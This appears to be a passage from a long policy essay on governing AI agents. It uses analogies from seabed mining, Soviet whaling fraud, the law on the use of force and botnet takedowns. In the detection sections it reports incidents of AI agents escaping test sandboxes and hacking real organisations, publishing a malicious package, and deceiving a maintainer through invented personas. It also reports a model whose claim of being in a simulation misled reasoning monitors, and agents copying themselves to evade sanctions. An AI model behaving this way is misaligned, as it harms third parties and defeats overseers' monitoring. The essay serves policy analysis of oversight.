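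Finke surveyed older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end because it had done its job. Their exit provisions mostly cover a member that wants to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

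Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to accept them. Any party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up. If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

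The weak point is that the cap could lapse if the parties cannot agree on conditions. They may then extend it by two years or end it, but an extension also requires agreement, so a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal and wait. Antarctic krill limits lapsed in a similar way in 2024. A better default would keep the cap in place until the parties agreed to change it, although fewer governments might then sign. The trouble caused by the deadline in the seabed mining treaty is a good reason to choose the default carefully.

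### The common heritage and the 1994 agreement

Potato-sized lumps of rock called polymetallic nodules cover parts of the Pacific floor, four kilometres or more below the surface. They contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that countries with the right technology might divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed that it belong to everyone.

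The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea in Article 136, which calls the Area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Under Article 137, no state may claim any part of the Area. All rights to its minerals belong to humanity as a whole, and the Authority acts on humanity's behalf. Members may not recognise mineral rights acquired any other way. The Authority must share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard to developing countries.

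Industrial countries disliked how the Convention put this into practice. It limited how much miners could produce and obliged them to share technology with the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. In July 1994, a few months before the Convention entered into force, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote these provisions. It removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, freed states from having to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and gave countries that consumed or invested heavily in minerals more power to block decisions. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention.

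The Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, has about 170 members and these main organs:

- The Assembly, where every member has a vote, elects the Council and sets general policy.
- The Council, with 36 members, adopts mining rules and approves contracts. It reserves seats for large consumers, investors and exporters of minerals and for developing countries with special interests.
- The Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, examines applications and drafts rules.
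- The Secretariat handles daily business. The Enterprise has never mined anything.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the Law of the Sea Tribunal in Hamburg, settles disputes between contractors, states and the Authority. On paper, the Authority and the Chamber cover all seven functions an institution might need.

The International Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Each contract gives its holder the sole right to explore an area for one type of mineral for 15 years, but not to mine it commercially. To get a contract, a company needs a member state to sponsor and supervise it. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", which would attract companies through weak supervision, as some flag states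 attract shipowners.

An applicant from an industrial country normally has to offer two nodule sites of equal estimated value. The Authority keeps one for developing countries or the Enterprise. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., or NORI, on areas reserved this way. But NORI belongs to The Metals Company, which is based in Canada, so much of the profit would go to foreign shareholders.

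### Why the mining code is unfinished

Metal prices were low in the 1990s, so there was little urgency at first. The Authority concentrated on rules for exploration, which it adopted for nodules in 2000 and for two other types of deposit by 2012. Serious drafting of the exploitation regulations, usually called the mining code, began only after that.

The code has to set how much miners pay, who receives the money, how much harm to marine life is acceptable, and who inspects machines on the Pacific seabed. Scientists know little about many of the species there, and the nodules they live on take millions of years to form. Much of the debate has been over whether anyone knows enough to write a code. More than 40 governments, including those of Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, now oppose mining until they know more about the risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, which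 campaigns against mining.

The voting rules then make delay easy, because the Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus and any one of its 36 members can hold them up. An individual mine is much harder to stop. An application that the Commission recommends goes through unless two-thirds of the Council reject it, including a majority of each voting group. Some groups have only four members, so two countries in one of them could save an application that the other 34 Council members opposed.

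An AI authority with the same rules could not agree on safety standards, yet it could almost never refuse a licence that its experts had recommended. The drafters of the 1994 agreement wanted to reassure investors. An AI treaty meant to prevent an irreversible failure should instead require broad support for each dangerous project.

### Nauru's deadline

The 1994 agreement also lets a state request that the Council finish the rules within two years if one of the state's companies intends to apply for a mining contract. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the Convention and whatever rules it has. Nauru made this request for NORI in June 2021.

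The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Members disagreed about whether the clause obliged them to approve an application or only to consider one, and they said nobody should mine commercially before the rules were complete. They set a new target of 2025 and missed that too. The Council met from 13 to 24 July 2026 and put the rules off again, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported. The annual session then closed without agreement, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

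The clause changed The Metals Company's calculations, although it did not produce a code. Its subsidiary NORI could have applied after July 2023 and tested what "provisionally approve" meant. NORI kept postponing the application, and in 2025 The Metals Company asked another government for approval instead.

### The American route

On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. His executive order relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 law that lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine there. The United States treats this mining as a freedom of the high seas, without claiming the seabed. Because it is not a member of the Authority, it does not consider itself bound by the Authority's rules.

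Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for an area that overlaps with seabed NORI explores under its contract with the Authority. In 2026 the subsidiary filed a new, combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. NOAA published the application in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026).

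The Authority cannot overrule NOAA, but it has some power over NORI. In July 2025 the Council asked the Commission to look into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga, TOML, have since taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the chamber's first contentious cases and the first judicial test of the limits on the Authority's discretion. The Council still extended NORI's exploration contract in July 2026. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that Nauru responded by expressing support for fair governance of the seabed. The Metals Company can thus stay in the Authority's system while it asks the United States for permission to mine outside it.

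Opponents have also turned to American courts, where two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September for certifying the exploration application, the first such step under the 1980 law since Trump took office. The groups say NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see, according to a press release by one of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Other companies are following, and on 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant with the law.

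### What the Authority has changed

Nobody had begun commercial mining in the Area by early December 2026, and supporters of a strong AI authority can reasonably give the International Seabed Authority some of the credit. For most of three decades, companies that wanted nodules sought its permission. It gave governments that opposed mining a place to meet and a vote, and their number grew there. Article 137 also gives its 170 members a legal reason to refuse American-licensed minerals. This matters because The Metals Company depends for its mining ship on Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a member.

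Economics may explain the absence of commercial deep-sea mining as well as the International Seabed Authority does. No one has shown that mining at such depths is profitable, and companies might have stayed away for years without any Authority. In Antarctica, a ban has kept miners out with a much smaller organisation behind it, so the Authority's size may not have mattered much.

Sceptics can point out that a large body can deadlock as thoroughly as a small one, and that a single powerful outsider may be able to go around it. The Authority's founders gave up much of their original scheme so that industrial countries would join, but the most important one, the United States, stayed out anyway. An AI authority without the United States or China would be much worse off, since either could build the most dangerous systems alone.

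Deadlock has also been less harmful on the seabed than it would be for AI. Members treat mining as forbidden until the Authority permits it, so the nodules stay on the seabed while they disagree. AI development currently needs no international permission, so if governments created an AI authority and then failed to agree on its rules, companies would continue developing AI. During a deadlock, a small treaty that banned large training runs until the parties agreed on standards would constrain AI more than a large organisation without such a ban.

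### Using force against an AI system in another country

An authority with the power to act would sooner or later meet a government that refused to let it in. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship blog, October 2026) raised the question of whether other states could then destroy or disable an AI system on that government's territory.

The lawful course is to ask the host state first. If it agrees to switch the system off, or lets foreign officials do it, no force is used against it. Without its consent, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force, with the main exception being self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A cyber operation that killed people or wrecked a power grid might qualify, but the theft of data and credentials from Hugging Face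 clearly would not.

An ownerless agent adds another difficulty because no state sent it. Some governments, including the American one, argue that a victim may act against a non-state attacker inside another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attack. The United States used this argument for its strikes in Syria in 2014, but many states and lawyers reject it. Terranova (2023), writing in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law* about non-state actors armed with AI, suggests several changes, including dropping the "unable" half of the test. That would be sensible, because hardly any government can be sure of stopping capable software that copies itself, and the present test could therefore expose cooperative countries to attack.

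Supporters of a full authority worry most about a system that has not yet attacked anyone. The traditional standard for using force before an attack comes from an 1837 British raid on the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A training run that might produce a dangerous model next year would not meet that standard. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, before it could start, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

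Hatz describes a strategy that would depend on such attacks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage could deter rival powers from racing to superintelligence, and they call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Governments may behave this way, but the Charter gives them no general right to sabotage a project just because it is dangerous.

States have one other legal argument, necessity. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and it cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the danger, as a government racing to build the same technology might have done. Necessity does not excuse aggression, so it would not cover bombing a data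 centre, though it could perhaps cover remotely disabling one rented server.

The Commission's own examples include the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. In March 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. When other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Two years later, states agreed on a convention that lets coastal countries intervene on the high seas after such accidents. Law that permits action can therefore come after the first emergency, provided that emergency is survivable.

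Governments could settle the matter earlier for AI by agreeing in a treaty that an authority may disable a member's data centre in defined circumstances. The member's consent would make the action much easier to defend, at least until the member withdrew. Under Finke's proposal, withdrawal would take four months. Countries that never joined would not have consented, and only the Security Council could authorise force against them. Both the United States and China can veto its decisions.

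## Can violations be detected?

All five views depend on somebody noticing violations, but they require different information. An authority can switch off a data centre only if it knows that someone there has broken the rules. A victim who sues needs a defendant, so giving every agent a responsible state works only if investigators can trace an agent to its principal. Hosts that refuse service have to recognise the agent but not its owner. Participants who write their own rules must be able to watch each other, as miners watched the neighbouring claims. Treaty inspectors need to know which country to visit. People who disagree about institutions for AI may really be disagreeing about how much outsiders can find out.

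The 1946 whaling treaty shows the risk of rules whose violations only the violators can see. Historians of the fraud that followed do not discuss AI, so the comparisons with AI are inferences.

### Blue whale units

Fifteen governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946. They wanted to conserve whales so that the industry could continue. The convention created the International Whaling Commission, which limited catches, closed some seasons and areas, and banned killing calves, nursing mothers and certain species.

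The Commission set a single annual Antarctic limit for all four species, measured in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because these quantities yielded about the same amount of oil. Unless a separate rule protected blue whales, a captain who found one of the last ones had good reason to kill it, since one chase brought in as much oil as six chases after sei whales.

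Members began discussing separate limits for each species in 1956, but Norway and the Netherlands opposed the idea, and the Commission adopted it for the Antarctic only in 1972. By then few blue whales were left. Limits on AI training that count only computing operations have a similar weakness, because an operation that helps teach a model to break into computers counts the same as one that improves a weather forecast.

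### How the Soviet fleets hid their catches

Governments reported their own whalers' catches to a central statistics bureau. Each factory ship, which processed the whales that smaller boats caught, had to carry an inspector, but the inspector came from the ship's own country. On Soviet ships, the ministry that ran the whaling fleets also appointed and paid the inspectors.

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) uses interviews and formerly secret reports to reconstruct what happened on board. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting a production target and 60% for beating it by a fifth. Planners often set the next year's target at the level of this year's catch, so a good season made the next one harder. Inspectors on one fleet wrote in 1967 that their main task was to help meet the targets and to reduce violations. That season the fleet killed 132 right whales, a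 protected species, and the inspectors issued a fine for one.

Every day or week, the inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" the figures. They deleted protected whales from the records or listed them as legal species, and added half a metre or a metre to the recorded lengths of whales slightly below the minimum. The true figures went into secret reports, because the ministry and its scientists still needed them.

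Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), compare the official and true Soviet catches in the Antarctic from 1946 to 1986:

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
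| All, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The Soviet Union reported about one in eighteen of the humpbacks it killed. It reported more fin whales than it caught, probably to account for the oil and meat of whales it could not admit to killing. Including the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales and did not report about 179,000 of them. In two seasons from 1959 to 1961, two fleets took nearly 25,000 humpbacks, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close for lack of whales.

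### Suspicion without an accusation

By the 1950s, other whalers suspected the Soviet fleets of breaking the rules because they had seen them hunting out of season. Scientists had evidence too. Researchers had fired numbered metal tags into humpbacks, and Soviet fleets returned two of the tags, saying they had found one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. In the early 1960s the Commission asked three outside scientists to assess the whale populations. Other countries' figures showed whales becoming scarcer and smaller, while the Soviet figures followed no pattern. The scientists left most of the Soviet data out of their analysis.

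No government made a formal accusation. Members had no procedure for reporting each other's violations, and Norwegian whalers and officials feared that the Soviet Union would leave if they spoke up. Nobody seems to have guessed how large the fraud was. Outsiders had good evidence that something was wrong, but they could not say which ship had killed which whale.

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. Soviet delegates first declined to discuss them while Norway and the Netherlands were temporarily outside the whaling convention. Later they wanted observers only from communist countries, and then they demanded a new division of the catch before they would agree. Observers could have exposed extensive violations, since 60% of Soviet kills in the Antarctic broke the rules, according to a secret Soviet report from 1961.

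### What observers changed

Observers finally went aboard in 1972. In the 1971–72 season the three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic had taken 2,134 blue whale units, more than twice their quota. Ivashchenko and Clapham say illegal catches on this scale then ended, although smaller frauds continued. Observers were probably a major reason, but there were also far fewer whales left to catch.

The scheme was obviously flawed because Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Crews sometimes recorded three small minke whales as two larger ones. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that a Japanese observer would ask the crew for the score, and they would answer "3-2". Crews also invited observers to drink vodka in an officer's cabin while illegal whales came aboard.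 *What's the catch?* points out that even an honest observer had to sleep.

The full truth about Soviet whaling came from insiders. Under Soviet rules, staff had to destroy each whale's record, known as its passport, once scientists had analysed it. The biologist Dmitry Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of these records. In November 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, revealed the fraud at a conference of marine mammal scientists. Former Soviet biologists helped to correct the catch figures.

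*Stretching the truth* compares the sperm whale lengths in Tormosov's records with those Japan reported for the same years, and concludes that Japan had also falsified its statistics. Honest logs from one AI company might likewise help investigators recognise implausible logs from another. But Tormosov's records survived only because he disobeyed the rules. AI companies should have to keep their agents' logs for years and give someone else copies, or at least digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes.

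### Four things to find out about an agent

Harm by an AI agent is harder to trace than an illegal whale catch, which at least had a ship and a crew. An investigator must work out that an AI did it, which system it was, where it is running and who, if anyone, is its principal. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) cites Alan Chan and colleagues, who define the visibility of agents as knowing "when, where, how, and by whom certain agents are being used." Interface adds that an agent may hand parts of its task to other agents or to people, which increases the number of parties who might be responsible.

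Even the first step of detection can be hard. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach 2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people online and used them to put pressure on the project's maintainer, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. To the maintainer, it would have looked like a disagreement with several impatient programmers.

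Palisade Research, an American non-profit, has tried to catch AI hackers with decoy servers. The servers contain hidden instructions that a language model may follow but an ordinary hacking program will not. They also measure how fast the attacker replies, since people type slowly. By early 2025 they had recorded more than eight million attacks, of which eight seemed to come from AI agents. The number of attacks by AI agents must be much higher now. The method will miss more agents as developers train their models to ignore hidden instructions.

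Identifying the system may be easier. Mingjie Sun and colleagues showed in 2025 that a classifier could tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text 97% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Genetic tests on whale meat in shops similarly identify the species without the whaler's help. But the commands an AI uses to break into a computer carry fewer signs of style than an essay, and further training can change how a model writes. A match would also identify only the model, and thousands of people may be running copies of it.

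A network address usually leads to the last computer an agent used. That computer may belong to another victim, as when OpenAI's agents worked through other people's accounts in July. To trace the agent further, an investigator needs records from each host in the chain, and those hosts may be in different countries.

Investigators have been most successful at finding the principal when the model ran on its developer's own computers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude against about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The company warned that such systems can now do the work of whole teams of skilled hackers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to Claude and close their accounts. If the hackers had downloaded an open model and run it themselves, no developer could have read their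 instructions.

### Months without anyone noticing

Developers should find their own agents the easiest to trace, because they keep full logs and want to know what happened. OpenAI took at least a week to notice the July escape (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*), which turned out to be relatively fast.

After OpenAI disclosed that incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests for something similar. Within two days, it found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in tests going back to April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic and its testing partner had thought the test machines were cut off from the internet. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

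In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. PyPI thus caught the harmful code fairly quickly, but Anthropic discovered that its own model had written it only when it reviewed its records in July.

The search had also missed an intrusion from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and no other case as serious turned up. Preparing for the outside review made Anthropic look again, so the review helped with detection before it had properly begun.

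Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen worked reliably. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Soviet inspectors' reports were unreliable for the same reason, since the people breaking the rules helped to write them. Investigators should give more weight to a record of what an agent did than to its explanation.

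### What developers disclose

A developer that finds a violation may keep quiet about it. According to Collins (2026), OpenAI hid for weeks that an agent had hijacked a German wiki forum. Anthropic told the victims three days after finding the intrusions and published an account three days after that, but both disclosures were voluntary.

Routine disclosure is also limited. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. These figures are about a year old, and some developers probably disclose more now.

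European Union law requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. These notices are useful, but like the catch reports of the 1950s, they come from the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain, so somebody needs a way to check them.

### Watching the computers

Large data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, partly by counting cooling units on the roofs. These estimates show roughly how much computing a site could do, but not what it is doing.

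Cloud companies can see more, including who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. A customer who runs 5,000 chips at full power for two months is probably training a large model, and the provider can tell this without reading the customer's data. But an agent on one rented server looks much like any other small customer. If it runs in a sealed processor, the provider cannot see what the agent is doing, even with a court order.

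Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the owner's account of its training runs. Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a share f of a site's chips took part in a banned run and inspectors pick n chips at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is

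1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the chips are involved in a violation, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors who sample chips this way would do better than observers on whaling ships, who could miss a catch if they were asleep when it came aboard. But the snapshots must be hard to forge, and inspectors must know where the chips are, because sampling declared chips would not reveal an undeclared fleet.

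### Do dangerous models need large sites?

Supporters of treaties and full authorities reply that the most dangerous systems need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can find them even if small agents escape notice. This is largely right for training the most capable new models, because companies need huge sites to do it and a rival government can see those sites from orbit.

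It is less true of models slightly behind the leaders. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, then one of the best open models, on 2,048 chips in under two months. Those chips would draw perhaps three megawatts, which a large data centre could supply without looking any different from outside. Training can also be spread across many sites. In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect used contributors' computers around the world to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). Inspectors would have found no single site to visit, though the model was far from the largest of its day and training across slow connections is inefficient.

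Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. OpenAI released an open model in August 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip, and a smaller one that runs on a good laptop. Epoch AI estimated that month that the best open models that run on one expensive gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. If that gap has held, by the middle of 2027 a desktop computer will be able to run a model comparable to those in the July 2026 incident.

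That may be too pessimistic about detection, because the estimate rests on benchmarks, and small models often do worse at long practical tasks than their scores suggest. One gaming card also supports only a few agents at a time, so an operation with thousands of copies would need thousands of cards. However, those cards could be spread across thousands of inconspicuous places.

Monitoring computing power could therefore support a treaty on training, provided inspectors are independent and can enter the sites. But investigators would have to rely on victims, hosting companies and payment companies to find an ownerless agent built on last year's open model.

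### A tracing trial

Nobody has published good figures on how often such investigators succeed. Deliberate trials could provide them, but the known incidents cannot because they leave out agents that nobody caught.

Nuclear scientists already run something similar. An international working group sends laboratories samples of nuclear material whose history only the organisers know. The laboratories report what they can after 24 hours, a week and two months.

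For AI, the organisers would release harmless agents onto computers whose owners had agreed to take part. Some would run on a developer's own service, others on open models, rented servers or sealed processors. Some would have a principal who was trying to hide, and others would pay their own bills. The organisers would also include attacks by people, because otherwise investigators could score well by blaming AI for every attack. Investigators would start with only the evidence a victim would have. They would have to say whether an AI was responsible and, if so, name the model, the host and the principal, or report that there was no principal.

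The scores could be compared with the detection rate needed for deterrence. In the earlier example, an agent would gain 60 from a fraud but could lose a record worth 100. If investigators never accuse an honest agent, they must identify the guilty one more than 60% of the time to deter it. Tracing 45 agents out of 50 would be convincing, since the true success rate would then probably lie between 78% and 97%. Tracing 33 would be inconclusive, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 80%.

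Scoring each question separately would also help in choosing among the five views. If investigators usually found the host but seldom the principal, refusal of service would look more promising than liability. If they could name the principal only when a developer opened its logs, a duty to keep and share those logs would be more useful than another register. If they failed with open models on rented servers even after two months, no institution that waits for a violation before acting could do much about ownerless agents.

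## Can a sanction reach software that copies itself and moves?

Even if investigators trace a fraud to an ownerless agent, punishing it may achieve little. Miners, shipowners and states, by contrast, have something to lose, and other people can recognise them afterwards. A Californian miner who broke the rules could lose a claim he had spent weeks digging, and a shipowner loses money every day that inspectors hold the ship in port. A state that cheats on a treaty can't move to another continent and start again under a new name.

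An AI agent may be hard to sanction. Researchers have shown in controlled tests that AI agents can copy themselves to other machines. If hosts blacklist one copy, another may carry on under a new identity, which undermines one of the main conditions for a collective sanction. An agent that spends its income as soon as it arrives leaves little to confiscate. It can also keep running as long as one host accepts it.

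A sanction can work on someone it doesn't frighten. A burglar in prison can't rob houses, even if he doesn't mind being there. An agent that doesn't mind losing a copy still needs a computer, so hosts could stop it if enough of them refused to run it.

### One willing host

Suppose that 100 hosts could run a banned agent, and that each independently refuses it with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the agent will probably find a host. With only five hosts, the chance that all refuse is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. To reach 95% with 100 hosts, each would have to refuse about 99.95% of the time, accepting only about one request in 2,000.

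Hosts also have to keep refusing. If the five hosts each decided again every month, the chance that all of them refused all year would be about 55%. Most companies' policies are more stable than that, but their owners, staff and finances change.

Real hosts also influence one another. If 95 small hosts copied the blacklist of the five largest, only five decisions would matter, and the chance that every host refuses would return to 95%. But refusals can also make later refusals less likely, because each one leaves the agent willing to pay the remaining hosts more. The last few hosts get the highest offers, so a 0.99 chance of refusal is probably too optimistic for them.

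Other companies can refuse to serve a host, which needs an internet connection and a way to receive payments. If they cut off nine out of ten hosts that accepted the agent, each of the 100 hosts would have only a 0.001 probability of being available to it. The chance that the agent found no host would rise from 37% to about 90%.

In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after a *Washington Post* reporter showed them evidence that criminals were using its servers to control several botnets. These networks of hijacked computers had sent much of the world's spam, and its volume fell by more than half almost at once. One botnet, Srizbi, was designed to look for new instructions at other internet addresses. The security company FireEye registered those addresses before the criminals could, but it ran short of money after about two weeks and the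 criminals regained control, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security.

Hosts also differ in size. Suppose five companies own 90% of the suitable computing power and 95 small hosts share the rest equally. An agent accepted by only one small host can use about a thousandth of the total. Qu and colleagues similarly write that centralised control affects how common such agents are but can't rule them out. Limiting an agent to one small host would make a fraud that needs thousands of copies much harder, but would do little to prevent a single well-chosen break-in.

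### The Morris worm

Two earlier self-copying programs show what the owners of affected computers can do. Neither involved AI, so the comparisons with agents are inferences. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines a worm as a program that runs independently, lives off its host's resources and can send complete working copies of itself to other machines. This nearly describes an ownerless agent, except that a worm takes its computing power without paying.

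Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on 2 November 1988. The first reports came at nine that evening, and by early morning it was running on thousands of computers, many of which became extremely slow. The press put the number at 6,000, out of more than 60,000 then on the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher thought the true total was between 1,000 and 3,000.

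University programmers did most of the work of removing the worm. By late the next night a group at Berkeley had posted repairs for the flaws it used, and by Friday evening most sites were free of it. But nobody was in charge, and people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites unplugged themselves from the network, which protected them but made it harder to hear about the repairs. Staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, received conflicting advice and had no expert to tell them which was right.

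The institution that followed was small. Within days, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of an institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to set up a response team in Pittsburgh, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). DARPA announced it on 6 December as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the first of its kind in the country. People could report attacks to CERT and get advice, but it could not make anyone install a repair. Hundreds of similar teams now exist around the world.

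Federal prosecutors charged Morris in 1989 under a 1986 law that no one had yet used against a worm. A jury convicted him the following year, and he received a fine, probation and 400 hours of community service, according to *The Morris Worm*. By then the worm had been gone for more than a year. The conviction may have deterred other programmers, but the computers' owners had to remove the worm themselves.

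They had strong reason to, since the worm stopped their machines from working and brought them no benefit. It was also easy to notice and could not change its methods. A host would want to keep an ownerless agent that pays its bills and causes no trouble.

### The coalition against Conficker

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, was much harder to remove. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Millions of owners had not installed the patch, and many did not notice the worm because it used so little of their computers' capacity.

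Every day, each infected computer used a formula to generate the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's unknown author could work out the list in advance and needed to register only one name. Researchers worked out the formula too, but they had to block every name on the list to cut off the author. Hosts trying to exclude an agent face the same problem, because the agent needs only one of them.

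A small company, Support Intelligence, began registering the names largely at its own expense. On 3 February 2009, people from security companies, domain registries, the FBI and ICANN met in Atlanta and agreed to do it together. Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. It became known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members included:

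- Microsoft, AOL and the security companies Symantec, F-Secure, Arbor Networks and Support Intelligence
- ICANN and several registry operators, including VeriSign, Neustar, Afilias and China's CNNIC
- researchers from Georgia Tech and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious software

The members were volunteers, and one told The Rendon Group that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". But few members were indispensable at first. Three companies ran all five of the top-level domains that the first version of the worm used. ICANN waived its fees for the blocked names, and CNNIC joined quickly when the second version began to use Chinese domain names. By the day of the announcement, the group had registered every name on the lists for the next ten days.

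The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, spread over about 110 top-level domains, most of which belonged to individual countries. If the group missed one name in 10,000, it would have had a 98% chance of blocking all 250 names on an old list, but less than a 1% chance of blocking all 50,000 on a new one. But each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would reach only about 1% of the machines in a day.

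ICANN had less than three weeks to contact more than 100 country registries before the longer lists came into use on 1 April. Most cooperated, and on that day the group blocked every name. But in March the group had failed to register two names on the older lists (three, according to another passage in the review), which helped the author move machines to the new version. Nearly a million machines changed over in all.

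The new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another without using domain names, so the coalition could not stop these updates by blocking names. In April the author, or someone the author had let in, used this route to install a program that tried to frighten people into paying for fake security software.

### What Conficker's opponents learned

The coalition never got the worm off most of the computers. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN's security team, cites an estimate that about seven million computers were still infected in October 2009. Members described this part of the effort to The Rendon Group in terms such as "absolute failure". They had free removal tools but no way to make millions of owners use them. Owners of counterfeit copies of Windows were especially unlikely to install repairs.

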